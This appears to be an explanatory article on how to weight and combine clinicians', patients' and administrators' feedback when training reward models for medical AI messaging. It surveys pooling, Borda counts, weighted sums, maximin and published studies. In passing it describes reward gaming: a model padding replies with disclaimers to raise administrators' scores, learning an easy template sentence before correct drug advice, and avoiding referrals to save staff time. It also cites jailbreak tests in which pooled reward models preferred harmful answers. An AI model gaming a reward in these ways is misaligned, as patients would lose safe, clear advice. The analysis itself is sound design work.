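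Quality standards seem to suit a graded score better than fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues score a note by the share of questions it passes, so a good note can fail a few. This makes sense for content, because a missing follow-up date is a flaw in one note and irrelevant in another. The best argument for strictness concerns format, which a template can enforce. Colleagues need to find the same information in the same place every time, and an unusual layout slows them down even if the note is better written. Content should be graded, preferably by clinicians and patients where they are the ones who can judge it. Administrators would then have a short list of their own things to check, such as whether a message reached the right department.

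### The organisation's own interests

Administrators also want things that have little to do with how good an answer is, such as less staff time per message, more patients seen, more revenue and less legal risk. There is a reasonable case for counting staff time, because a nurse who spends ten minutes on a message that needed two has eight fewer minutes for other patients. Those patients never get to rate the answer, and clinicians and patients who rate one answer at a time have no reason to consider them.

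Managers' ratings are a poor measure of staff time, however, because a rating can also reflect anything else the manager has in mind. Researchers who study hospital operations usually calculate such burdens directly. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for patients who are waiting in an emergency department while the right ward is full. It weighs the drawbacks of sending them to a less suitable ward against those of a longer wait. A developer could similarly record how many minutes staff spend on each message and subtract a small penalty for that time from the reward. But a model could save the most staff time by never telling anyone to call, so staff time should only decide between answers that clinicians already accept as safe.

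Billing is harder to defend as a source of reward. A more thorough note from an AI scribe can support a higher charge honestly, by recording work the doctor did but would have forgotten to write down, or dishonestly, by making the visit sound more complex than it was. Revenue rises in both cases, so a reward based on revenue would encourage both. Rewarding accurate and complete notes would bring in the honest revenue anyway, so there is no good reason to reward billing itself.

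Liability is a more difficult case because the fear of a lawsuit often coincides with the fear of harming someone. Clinical validity already covers the risk when the two coincide, but otherwise the organisation may simply want someone else to take the blame. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), describes a California bill, AB 2575, that would have restricted one way of shifting blame by barring companies and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI, and not the AI's error, was the legal cause of the harm. The governor vetoed the bill, objecting to other parts of it. A hospital may therefore still benefit from answers that formally leave the decision to a clinician, even if the clinician has no time to make it.

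These interests also conflict, since administrators, like patients, are not a single group. Reply C, the template, protects the hospital from giving wrong advice but creates a call that someone has to answer. The legal department might love it while the clinic manager does not, so the 0.90 in the example could easily be an average of two opposed views.

### When a compliant answer withholds advice

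Suppose the patient sends her question on a Friday evening and has ibuprofen at home. If she takes it while she waits for Monday, Reply C has failed her on the one point that mattered, even though it passes every check a compliance officer is likely to write.

The law probably doesn't require reply C. California's disclosure law covers the notice and the contact details, but doesn't restrict the rest of the message. AB 1979 will allow AI to provide patient education and help patients find information, so the hospital could plausibly add that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin and that she should speak to a pharmacist before taking it. Telling her which painkiller to take instead would be closer to treatment. The boundary is uncertain, and the FDA's position on software that advises patients is another reason for care. But leaving out even the general warning reflects the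 hospital's caution more than any clear legal duty.

The hospital could also have a nurse read reply B before it goes out, which takes a few minutes. A licensed professional would then have made the clinical decision, and California would no longer require the AI notice. The conflict is then largely between medicine and staff time, not medicine and the law, and the hospital is free to resolve it in the patient's favour.

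A nurse's review helps only if the nurse actually checks the draft. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, and considers it worse when decisions are urgent. The Medical Board of California quotes the legislator who introduced AB 1979, who cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they were helped by a systematically biased model. If nurses approve drafts without thinking, patients get no protection in return for losing the notice that AI wrote the message.

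### When the notice buries the message

Disclaimers conflict with clear communication because California requires them at the top of a letter or email, where the reader most needs the answer. The conflict can be small. "AI wrote this message. To reach a nurse, call 555-0100" takes ten words and appears to meet both legal requirements. But a hospital's lawyers may want to add that the message isn't medical advice, that AI makes mistakes, that patients in an emergency should call 911 and that nobody monitors replies. The patient may then have to read a hundred words before she reaches the answer, and the preview on her phone may show only the disclaimer.

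A rule that checks for the notice would pass both versions. If administrators tend to prefer more cautious messages, their ratings could make matters worse, because the model can raise its score by adding warnings. The FDA recommends that software for clinicians avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. Patients, who have less training and may be frightened, surely need this at least as much.

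A better approach is to write the shortest notice the law allows, test it on patients and have software attach it to every message. In experiments that Cosma and colleagues cite, readers trusted advice less when it carried an AI label, so patients should still rate messages with the notice attached. If the notice lowers every answer's score by about the same amount, it will hardly affect training, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores.

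The law sometimes requires clarity. When a California health plan denies, delays or changes care, SB 1120 requires it to give "a clear and concise explanation of the reasons", along with the criteria it used and the clinical grounds. A program can confirm that a letter contains these parts, and a physician can confirm that the grounds are accurate. Patients are the best judges of whether the explanation is clear, so in this case their feedback is evidence of compliance.

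## What happens when all the feedback is pooled?

The simplest way to use feedback from clinicians, patients and administrators is to train one reward model on all their comparisons. Each comparison counts equally in training, so each group's stakeholder weight is roughly its share of the comparisons. This weighting can look neutral because nobody chose it, but a group's share often depends on what its comparisons cost to collect. If a hospital had 100,000 comparisons from patients and added physicians' verdicts on 7,034 pairs, the number that Lyu and colleagues collected, clinicians would have a weight of less than 7%.

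### Weights by head count

In the warfarin example, suppose each rater always picks the reply their group scores higher. From best to worst, clinicians then rank the replies A, B, C, patients rank them B, A, C, and administrators rank them C, A, B. The table shows, for four mixes of raters, how often each reply would beat one of the other two chosen at random.

| Clinicians / patients / administrators | A: thorough and technical | B: short and plain | C: template and referral |
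|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 55% | 15% | 80% |
| Equal thirds | 67% | 50% | 33% |

A reward model trained on these comparisons gives its highest score to the reply that wins most often. The hospital would get B, A or C depending on which group supplied most of the labels, even if each group's preferences stayed the same.

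When the three groups contribute equally, reply A ranks first even though B has the higher average score (0.68 against 0.60). Patients prefer B by 0.50 points, while administrators prefer A by only 0.05. But a comparison records only which reply the rater picked, so the administrators' slight preference cancels out the patients' strong one, and the clinicians, who prefer A, decide the result.

Real raters are less consistent, and how often they choose one response over another partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores in the warfarin example multiplied by ten. Patients would still choose B over A 99% of the time, but administrators would choose A over B only 62% of the time. With equal shares, B would then come first, winning 58% of its comparisons while A won 54%. The outcome therefore depends on how consistently raters choose,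 which has nothing to do with whose needs matter more.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's identity or aim. When there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

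Borda count of an answer = average, over the other answers, of the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it

The percentages in the table are Borda counts. The proof follows from how training changes each score. Raising an answer's score lowers the total penalty if the Bradley–Terry formula predicts too few wins for it, and lowering the score does so if the formula predicts too many. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since all the answers are compared against the same set of answers, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answer that wins more often must end up with the higher score.

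With equal shares, for example, the fitted scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. The formula predicts that A beats B 61% of the time and beats C 72% of the time. The true figure is 67% in both cases, so the model underestimates A's win rate against B and overestimates it against C, although the average of the two predictions is correct.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats training as a kind of voting, explains that real reward models can depart from the Borda ranking because the same parameters have to score every answer. In some constructed cases, such a model ranks an answer below one that every rater liked less. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025)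 shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model straight from comparisons, also follows the Borda count, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Borda count tends to favour compromises. Reply A wins with equal shares partly because it is the second choice of both patients and administrators. A hospital may want a compromise, but it can also be an answer that nobody much likes. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average score.

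The ranking also depends on which answers the raters saw. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so a hospital whose model drafts ten versions of its template could change the ranking without collecting any new opinions. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives each near-copy less weight, but developers must first decide which answers count as similar.

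Many developers reduce several raters' choices to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule. Suppose administrators supply 55% of the votes on every pair, clinicians 25% and patients 20%. Training on all the votes puts A first, with a Borda count of 62.5% against 55% for C, but training on only the majority verdicts puts C first, because administrators decide every pair. Taking the majority view of three physicians, as Lyu and colleagues did, is much safer, since all the votes come from one group.

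Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose patients supply 40% of the comparisons and the other two groups 30% each. With honest answers, response A wins 65% of its comparisons and response B, which patients prefer, wins 55%. If patients falsely choose response C over A, A's share falls to 45% and B comes first. Individual patients are unlikely to coordinate, but a department with a stake in the outcome might.

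A better formula can't fix all of this, because anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the average score. Suppose half the raters prefer a new answer to the old one by 3 points and the other half prefer the old one by 1 point. The new answer is better on average. If the first half preferred it by only 1 point and the other half preferred the old one by 3, it would be worse on average. But raters who always choose the answer they prefer would split evenly in both cases.

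Asking raters for numerical scores instead of comparisons would help in principle, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to scores in the usual way learns their average. But clinicians and patients might use the scale differently.

### When the model can't see what raters were judging

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, the reward model could predict the aim from the question, because the harmlessness raters had mostly seen questions designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite aim.

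If clinicians judged only questions about drugs and patients judged only questions about daily life, a reward model trained on the pooled feedback could learn to apply each group's standards only to the topic that group judged. Patients would then have almost no say in how the language model explains drugs, even if they supplied most of the comparisons.

The researchers tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer in 52% of the pairs. One trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 4%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The pooled model preferred the harmful answer in 25%. A pooled health model could similarly prefer a clear and friendly answer that contains a dangerous error.

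Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. One version predicts an average and a spread, and the other assigns probabilities to ten score levels. Developers can then judge an answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. When the researchers compared answers by the score each had only a 1% chance of falling below, the two versions rated the harmful answer higher in 20% and 13% of pairs, and their accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The benefit came entirely from using the bottom of the range, because both versions did worse than the ordinary pooled model when the researchers used the average instead.

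The method can also reveal hidden disagreement. In the version with an average and a spread, visible differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were pooled. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell called detecting such disagreement the method's main use. However, a wide range doesn't show who disagrees, and a hospital that records each rater's group can compare the groups directly. The method is more useful for differences that nobody recorded, such as those between patients who worry about cost and patients who dread injections.

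The size of the predicted spread is hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either. They prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, each for whether the answer meets a certain standard, are enough to fix the scale. A clinician could supply both by marking an answer as poor, acceptable or good. Their experiments used labels from other AI models, and the method improved results on four datasets where raters disagreed.

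### Keeping the groups apart

All the main alternatives to pooling work best if the hospital records who made each comparison, which takes almost no effort. It helps to identify individual raters as well as groups. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but that two per rater can, under some assumptions.

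The smallest change is to reweight the comparisons. If patients supplied 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons and clinicians and administrators supplied 1,000 each, counting each clinician or administrator comparison eight times as much as a patient comparison would give the three groups equal weight. This requires no new labels, but mistakes in those comparisons also count eight times as much. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 4,200 equally weighted ones. Sampling clinicians' comparisons more often has a similar effect, and the model may start to memorise them.

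*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models and reports that it works on real human preferences. The method needs a target dataset, so someone still has to decide whose judgements to aim for. Reweighted feedback is also still combined by Borda count. With equal weights, reply A would still win in the warfarin example if raters were consistent.

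If developers train a separate reward model for each group, the groups' labels no longer conflict during training, and developers must explicitly choose how to weight the models' scores. But each model learns only from its own group's labels, so the clinicians' model, which the hospital most needs for catching dangerous answers, would have the least data. Shirali and colleagues also warn that training and storing several models takes more resources.

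Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, compared pooled and separate models using 40 simulated raters in four equal groups. The groups disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or PhD-level, and humorous or serious. A model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted raters' choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance, because the groups' opposite preferences cancelled out. Separate models for the four groups were correct 92% of the time.

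Kim and colleagues also trained copies of a model on individual raters' comparisons and repeatedly averaged the copies. The averaged model started at chance too, but ten short steps of further training on a rater's own comparisons raised its accuracy to 93%. According to them, all the raters had taught the model to tell an elementary answer from a PhD-level one, so it only had to learn which kind each rater liked.

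This effect was weaker when the groups differed in size. When two of the four groups made up three quarters of the raters, accuracy after the same ten steps was 62%. Sampling the groups equally during training restored it to 92%, and doubling the length of training without equal sampling raised it to 91%.

The gains were smaller with real people. On 34 human annotators' comparisons of summaries, the best method reached 64% accuracy with the smallest model and 72% with the largest, compared with 61% and 66% for pooled training followed by the same individual adjustment. The simulated groups were also more opposed than clinicians and patients are likely to be. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study agreed with the original choices, mostly made by ordinary users, 60% to 64% of the time. The results imply that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, so much of the disagreement in a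 pooled dataset would exist even among physicians.

A reward model could need fewer of the scarce clinician labels if it first learned what the groups have in common from everyone's feedback. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a model trained on everyone's comparisons, which mostly reflects the majority, and then trains it further on the minority's alone. Patients' comparisons could teach such a model to recognise a detailed answer, and a modest number of clinicians' comparisons could then teach it that clinicians like detail. But patients can't teach it to recognise a wrong dose they don't notice, so clinicians' labels should mostly cover errors that patients miss.

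Another way to share is to build one model with a separate output for each group. Templin and colleagues do this in PiPrO, the two-group simulation, where a shared predictor gives one score for the community and one for physicians. An extra output adds only a few thousand parameters to a model with billions, so it needs far fewer labels than a new model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a more flexible version, low-rank reward modelling, in which the outputs represent common patterns of preference and each rater has a personal mix of them. Fitting a new rater takes very few comparisons if the existing patterns can describe what the rater wants. The model would fit a specialist badly if they objected to something no earlier rater had noticed.

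*MiCRo* (2025) models the raters as a mixture of unlabelled subgroups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and lets the mixture change with the question. This might suit patients, whose priorities vary.

A developer can also train a single reward model for all the groups and add a label such as "clinician" to the input to show which group is judging, which is easy to set up. Templin and colleagues describe a related method, ComPO, which trains a language model on preferences from Reddit and attaches the name of the community to each example. If there are few clinician examples, the reward model may learn to ignore the label and predict what patients would say. To check for this, a developer should set aside some pairs on which clinicians and patients disagreed and see whether changing the label changes the prediction. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026)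 studies replacing the label with a few of the rater's own judgements, from which the model infers what that person prefers.

If even these methods need more clinician labels than a hospital can afford, the hospital can try to get more use out of the labels it has. Lyu and colleagues condensed their physicians' rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by features such as urgency and whether the reader is a professional. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions, drawing on about 23 principles for each. This extended the physicians' influence to more than twice as many questions as they had reviewed, but a mistake in one principle could affect thousands of rubrics that no physician had checked.

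## How can separate scores be combined into one reward?

Once clinicians, patients and administrators each have a component score, the developer must choose a rule for combining the scores. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the three warfarin replies, with weights listed in the order clinicians, patients, administrators.

| Rule | A: thorough and technical | B: short and plain | C: template and referral | Winner |
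|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.48 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.68 | C |
| Maximin (lowest score) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | B |
| Product of scores | 0.180 | 0.284 | 0.108 | B |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

### The weighted sum

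The most common rule multiplies each group's score by its stakeholder weight and adds the results:

combined reward = clinicians' weight × clinicians' score + patients' weight × patients' score + administrators' weight × administrators' score

With weights of 0.6 for clinicians, 0.2 for patients and 0.2 for administrators, reply A earns a reward of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.72. The weights determine how much a rise in one score offsets a fall in another. A rise of 0.1 in the clinicians' score makes up for a fall of 0.3 in the patients' score, whether that fall is from 0.9 to 0.6 or from 0.3 to zero.

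A hospital may not need to agree on exact weights, because B wins whenever the weights are equal or close to equal. A wins only when clinicians have more than 53% of the weight, and C wins only when administrators have more than half, assuming the other two groups split the rest equally.

The weighted sum assumes that a difference of 0.1 means as much from one group as from another. It doesn't matter if one group marks more harshly overall, because taking 0.1 off all the administrators' scores would lower every reply's total by the same amount.

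### Why scale matters

Suppose the hospital replaces the administrators' ratings with a check that gives 1 to replies that follow the template and 0 to all others. Only C passes. If the three scores count equally, the totals are 1.3 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.7 for C, so C now ranks first. The weights are the same as before, but the administrators' gap between C and B has grown from 0.45 to 1, which more than doubles its effect on the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, notes that when developers add up raw rewards, the ones that vary most can dominate the total, whatever the intended weights.

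The usual remedy is to normalise each score before adding it:

normalised score = (score − average score) / standard deviation

In the pass-or-fail version, this puts B back in first place with a total of 0.85, against −0.08 for A and −0.77 for C.

However, normalising the scores also changes their effective weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding normalised scores has the same effect as dividing each weight by that score's standard deviation. A group that sees little difference between the answers therefore gains influence. Suppose the administrators find all three replies acceptable and score them 0.89, 0.88 and 0.90. The raw totals put B well ahead of A, at 2.48 to 2.19. After normalisation, A wins by 0.63 to 0.33, because the administrators' difference of 0.01 between A and B now counts for more than the clinicians'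 difference of 0.20. Measuring the standard deviation over many questions, rather than over a few answers to one question, makes this less likely.

It also matters whether developers normalise before or after they add the scores. In GRPO, a popular training method, the policy writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm normalises each answer's reward by measuring how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards first can hide differences between answers. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and two checks each give 0 or 1. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, the normalised totals are −0.71 and 0.71. The totals are the same if the other answer passes both, so the policy gets no extra credit for the second success. Normalising each check separately before adding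 gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. In tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, normalising separately produced better models, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

Liu and colleagues also found that when one goal is much easier than another, the model tends to pursue the easy one first, even if its weight is small. Adding a template sentence is much easier than giving correct advice about two drugs, so a health model might learn the first long before the second. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give the easy reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold.

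Another problem is the double counting that arises when two groups' scores both include correctness. Olaleye and colleagues correct for this by transforming the scores into uncorrelated components and applying the weights to those. But the correction can go too far and give a score a negative weight. With two scores whose weights are a and b, this happens to the one with the smaller weight when

correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

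Suppose only clinicians and administrators gave feedback, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If the correlation between their scores were above 0.6, for example 0.7, the corrected reward would train the model to displease administrators. Something similar happened in an experiment on mathematics problems, where the rewards for accuracy and format were almost identical. The format reward, which had the smaller weight, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In tests on tool use with three or four rewards, the method raised the training reward by almost 4% but did not improve accuracy on new questions. Asking each group about different things seems simpler and safer.

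### Balanced answers that a weighted sum misses

Suppose only clinicians and patients give scores, and the model can send one of three replies. Clinicians give the thorough reply 0.9 and patients give it 0.3. The scores are reversed for the plain reply, and both groups give the balanced reply 0.55. The balanced reply is on the trade-off curve because no other reply is better for both groups, but no weighted average of the scores ranks it first. With equal weights, it earns 0.55 and the other two earn 0.60. Shifting weight towards either group raises the score of that group's favourite and leaves the balanced reply at 0.55.

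The reason is visible on a graph with the clinicians' score along the bottom and the patients' score up the side. The thorough reply is at the lower right and the plain reply at the upper left. The balanced reply lies between them, just below the straight line that joins them, so the trade-off curve bends inwards there. A weighted sum works like a ruler that slides in from the top right-hand corner and selects the first reply it touches. The weights set the ruler's angle, but at every angle it touches either the thorough or the plain reply first. If both groups had given the balanced reply 0.65, it would lie above the line and would win whenever the clinicians' weight was between 0.42 and 0.58.

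A hospital that wants every reply to be both clear and sound needs a rule that rewards balance within each reply. The weighted sum can be defended on the grounds that a language model can vary its replies. If it sent the thorough reply half the time and the plain reply the other half, both groups' scores would average 0.60, which is better than 0.55. But each patient gets only one reply, and half of them would get one that patients rate at 0.3.

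### The lowest score and the product

The maximin rule sets the combined reward to the lowest score from any group. In the two-group example it chooses the balanced reply, by 0.55 to 0.30. In the warfarin example it chooses B, whose lowest score is 0.45, over A, whose lowest is 0.40.

B wins narrowly under maximin because its lowest score, 0.45 from administrators, is higher than A's lowest, 0.40 from patients. This comparison is valid only if a given score means the same thing from both groups. If administrators took 0.1 off every reply, B's lowest score would be 0.35 and A would win. Maximin also ignores every score above the lowest. A reply that all three groups rated at 0.46 would beat B, even though clinicians give B 0.70 and patients give it 0.90.

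Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the rule to training. Their policy maximises

lowest group's average score − β × drift from the starting model

where β sets the cost of drifting, as in ordinary RLHF. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the policy to do better for that group. If nobody recorded which group each rater belongs to, the algorithm assigns raters to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on those assignments and repeats.

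In a small test, 80% of the training preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF with GPT-2, an early language model, produced reviews that were positive but too long, while the maximin version produced positive, short ones. A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters and raters simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model beat the original one by each group's standards.

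| Training method | Majority: win rate | Minority: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, ten-to-one data | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The minority gained a lot, and the majority apparently lost nothing. But the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. The two groups in the film test were also not really in conflict, because a review can easily be positive and short. Clinicians, patients and administrators may be harder to satisfy together.

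This version of maximin also protects each group's average score, not its score on each answer. If the model sent reply B two thirds of the time and reply C the rest, every group's average would be at least 0.60, whereas always sending B would leave one group at 0.45. The mixture would therefore be chosen, even though a third of patients would not be told whether they could take ibuprofen.

Multiplying the scores is a compromise between the weighted sum and maximin. Raising one score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, as does raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. A gain of a given size therefore raises the product most when it goes to the lowest score, but gains in other scores still count. In the warfarin example, B wins with 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.45, or 0.284. In the two-group example, the balanced reply wins by 0.30 to 0.27.

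Changing the units of one group's scores doesn't affect how the product ranks replies, since doubling that group's scores doubles every reply's product. The ranking does depend on where each group's zero is, because a zero from any group makes the whole product zero. In the pass-or-fail version, administrators would therefore veto both A and B. Raw scores from a Bradley–Terry model can't be used in a product because their zero point is arbitrary. Some are negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

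Another option is to combine a minimum with an average. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedGUIDE* to choose questions for a medical test. They kept only questions whose ten quality ratings were all above 2 out of 5 and averaged above 3.

### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Voting rules use only each group's ranking of the replies, so they avoid comparing scores between groups. A Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place. Reply A gets four points, two from clinicians and one from each of the other groups. Under pairwise majority, A beats B because clinicians and administrators prefer A to B, and it beats C because clinicians and patients prefer A to C.

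These rules have the drawback of ignoring how strongly each group feels, so reply A wins, as it did when the three groups contributed equal shares of the pooled comparisons.

Majority preferences can also contradict one another. Suppose patients found reply A so hard to follow that they ranked it below C, the template. Clinicians and administrators would still prefer A to B, and clinicians and patients would still prefer B to C, but patients and administrators would now prefer C to A. Whichever reply the model sent, two of the three groups would have preferred the same alternative. Each reply would get three Borda points, so A would lose its lead over B even though no group had changed its preference between those two.

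The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- It ranks one option above another if every voter does.
- Its order for any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- It doesn't simply copy one voter's ranking.

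Pairwise majority fails the first condition, and Borda points fail the third. The theorem applies only to rules based on rankings. A weighted sum can meet all four conditions when they are restated for scores, but only if the groups' scores are comparable, which voting does not require.

Reward models can break even the second condition, because the same parameters score every answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen under Bradley–Terry training when a model scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. The model sometimes gets a unanimous comparison wrong because this improves the fit to many disputed ones. It can also override consistent majority preferences.

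Ge and colleagues propose an alternative that builds a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins, provided that the model can represent the result and that it doesn't override a unanimous preference. Other researchers have tried to repair the standard method:

- Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that more flexible models of a fixed size can still override unanimous preferences. In an idealised setting, the simple models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between answers evenly, but they can still override majorities.
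- Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, developed a training method that penalises such violations directly. On real preference data it produced 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training, so most of them remained.

Keeping the groups' scores separate gives partial protection, because an answer that scores higher than another on all three will also have a higher weighted sum, whatever positive weights are used. But each group's reward model can still mispredict what that group prefers.

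### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

The best-known theoretical case for the weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that each member of a society chooses between gambles consistently, so that their choices can be described as maximising the average of some score. He also assumed that society's choices are consistent in the same way, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. In 1955 he proved that, under these assumptions, society's score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores.

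The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it requires scores with a specific meaning. Clinicians' scores of 0.90 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.40 for C would have to mean that they consider sending B for certain just as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Raters who mark an answer 0.70 probably mean only that it is fairly good. The theorem also applies only when everyone agrees on the odds, so it doesn't cover cases where clinicians and patients disagree about how likely a drug is to cause bleeding.

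A common objection is that society should also care how benefits are distributed. With equal weights, a reply that scores 0.9 and 0.3 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.6 and 0.6. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out preferring the second because it is fairer, which is the main reason to consider maximin or the product instead. The objection is strongest when a low score means someone could be harmed, and weaker when it means a reader would have liked a friendlier tone.

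### Health systems with fixed weights

Several health models use a weighted sum with fixed weights, but they weight qualities of an answer and not groups of people. Nasimov, Abdusalomov and colleagues (2025), in *PatientEase*, built a system that rewrites rehabilitation instructions in plain language. Its reward is

α × readability + β × similarity of meaning + γ × factual accuracy

A formula scores readability by estimating the US school grade needed to understand the text. One language model measures how close in meaning the rewrite is to the original, and another estimates the probability that the rewrite follows from the original. A panel of language models also rates the rewrites to help train the reward model, and clinicians and patient educators check small batches.

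| Version | Simplification score (SARI) | School grade | Factually consistent | Human rating of simplicity (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.7 | 5.9 | 92.1% | 4.6 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 7.6 | 85.1% | 3.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved both readability and factual consistency, so the two goals don't seem to have been in serious conflict. But Nasimov and colleagues call α, β and γ tunable without reporting their values, so readers can't tell from the results which weights work. The readability score, e^(−grade/τ), also contains a hidden weight, because the developers choose τ. Going from grade 8 to grade 6 adds 0.10 to the score if τ is 10, but only 0.03 if τ is 2.

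The factual check can also miss omissions, because a rewrite that leaves something out can still follow from the original. In one of the published examples, an instruction about shortness of breath "during exertion" became general advice about shortness of breath. That omission is minor, but the same check could pass a rewrite that dropped a warning. The similarity score might catch the missing warning, but only if the developer gave that score enough weight.

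Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, do report their weights. Researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and other universities trained a small model on multiple-choice medical exams with a method called CRPO, whose reward is

10 × accuracy + reasoning format + 0.5 × consistency

Accuracy is 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The format score is 1 if the model separates its first impression from its analysis, and 1.5 if its conclusion also refers back to the analysis. Consistency ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model produces irrelevant text or switches language. The maximum is 12.

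With these weights, a right answer always beats a wrong one, because a right answer earns at least 10 and a wrong one at most 2. The other two scores, format and consistency, affect the ranking only among answers that are equally right or wrong. Their effect there is large, because CRPO normalises the total within each group of five answers. If all five are correct, the whole training signal comes from format and consistency, despite accuracy's weight of 10.

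The table compares CRPO with training that rewarded only accuracy and a general format. Both models had first learned from a stronger model's worked answers.

| Exam | Accuracy: simpler reward | Accuracy: CRPO | Faithful claims per answer: simpler reward | Faithful claims per answer: CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 51.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| MedMCQA | 48.9% | 58.1% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.1 | 10.7 |

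Accuracy rose on all three exams, so rewarding the format of the reasoning did not make the answers less accurate. The evidence is weaker for faithfulness, which means that medical claims are accurate and relevant to the case. CRPO rewards faithfulness only indirectly, through format, and language models counted the claims afterwards. CRPO's answers were also longer than those from the model trained with the simpler reward, which gave them room for more claims, yet on MedXpertQA they contained fewer faithful ones. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that people need to check the results.

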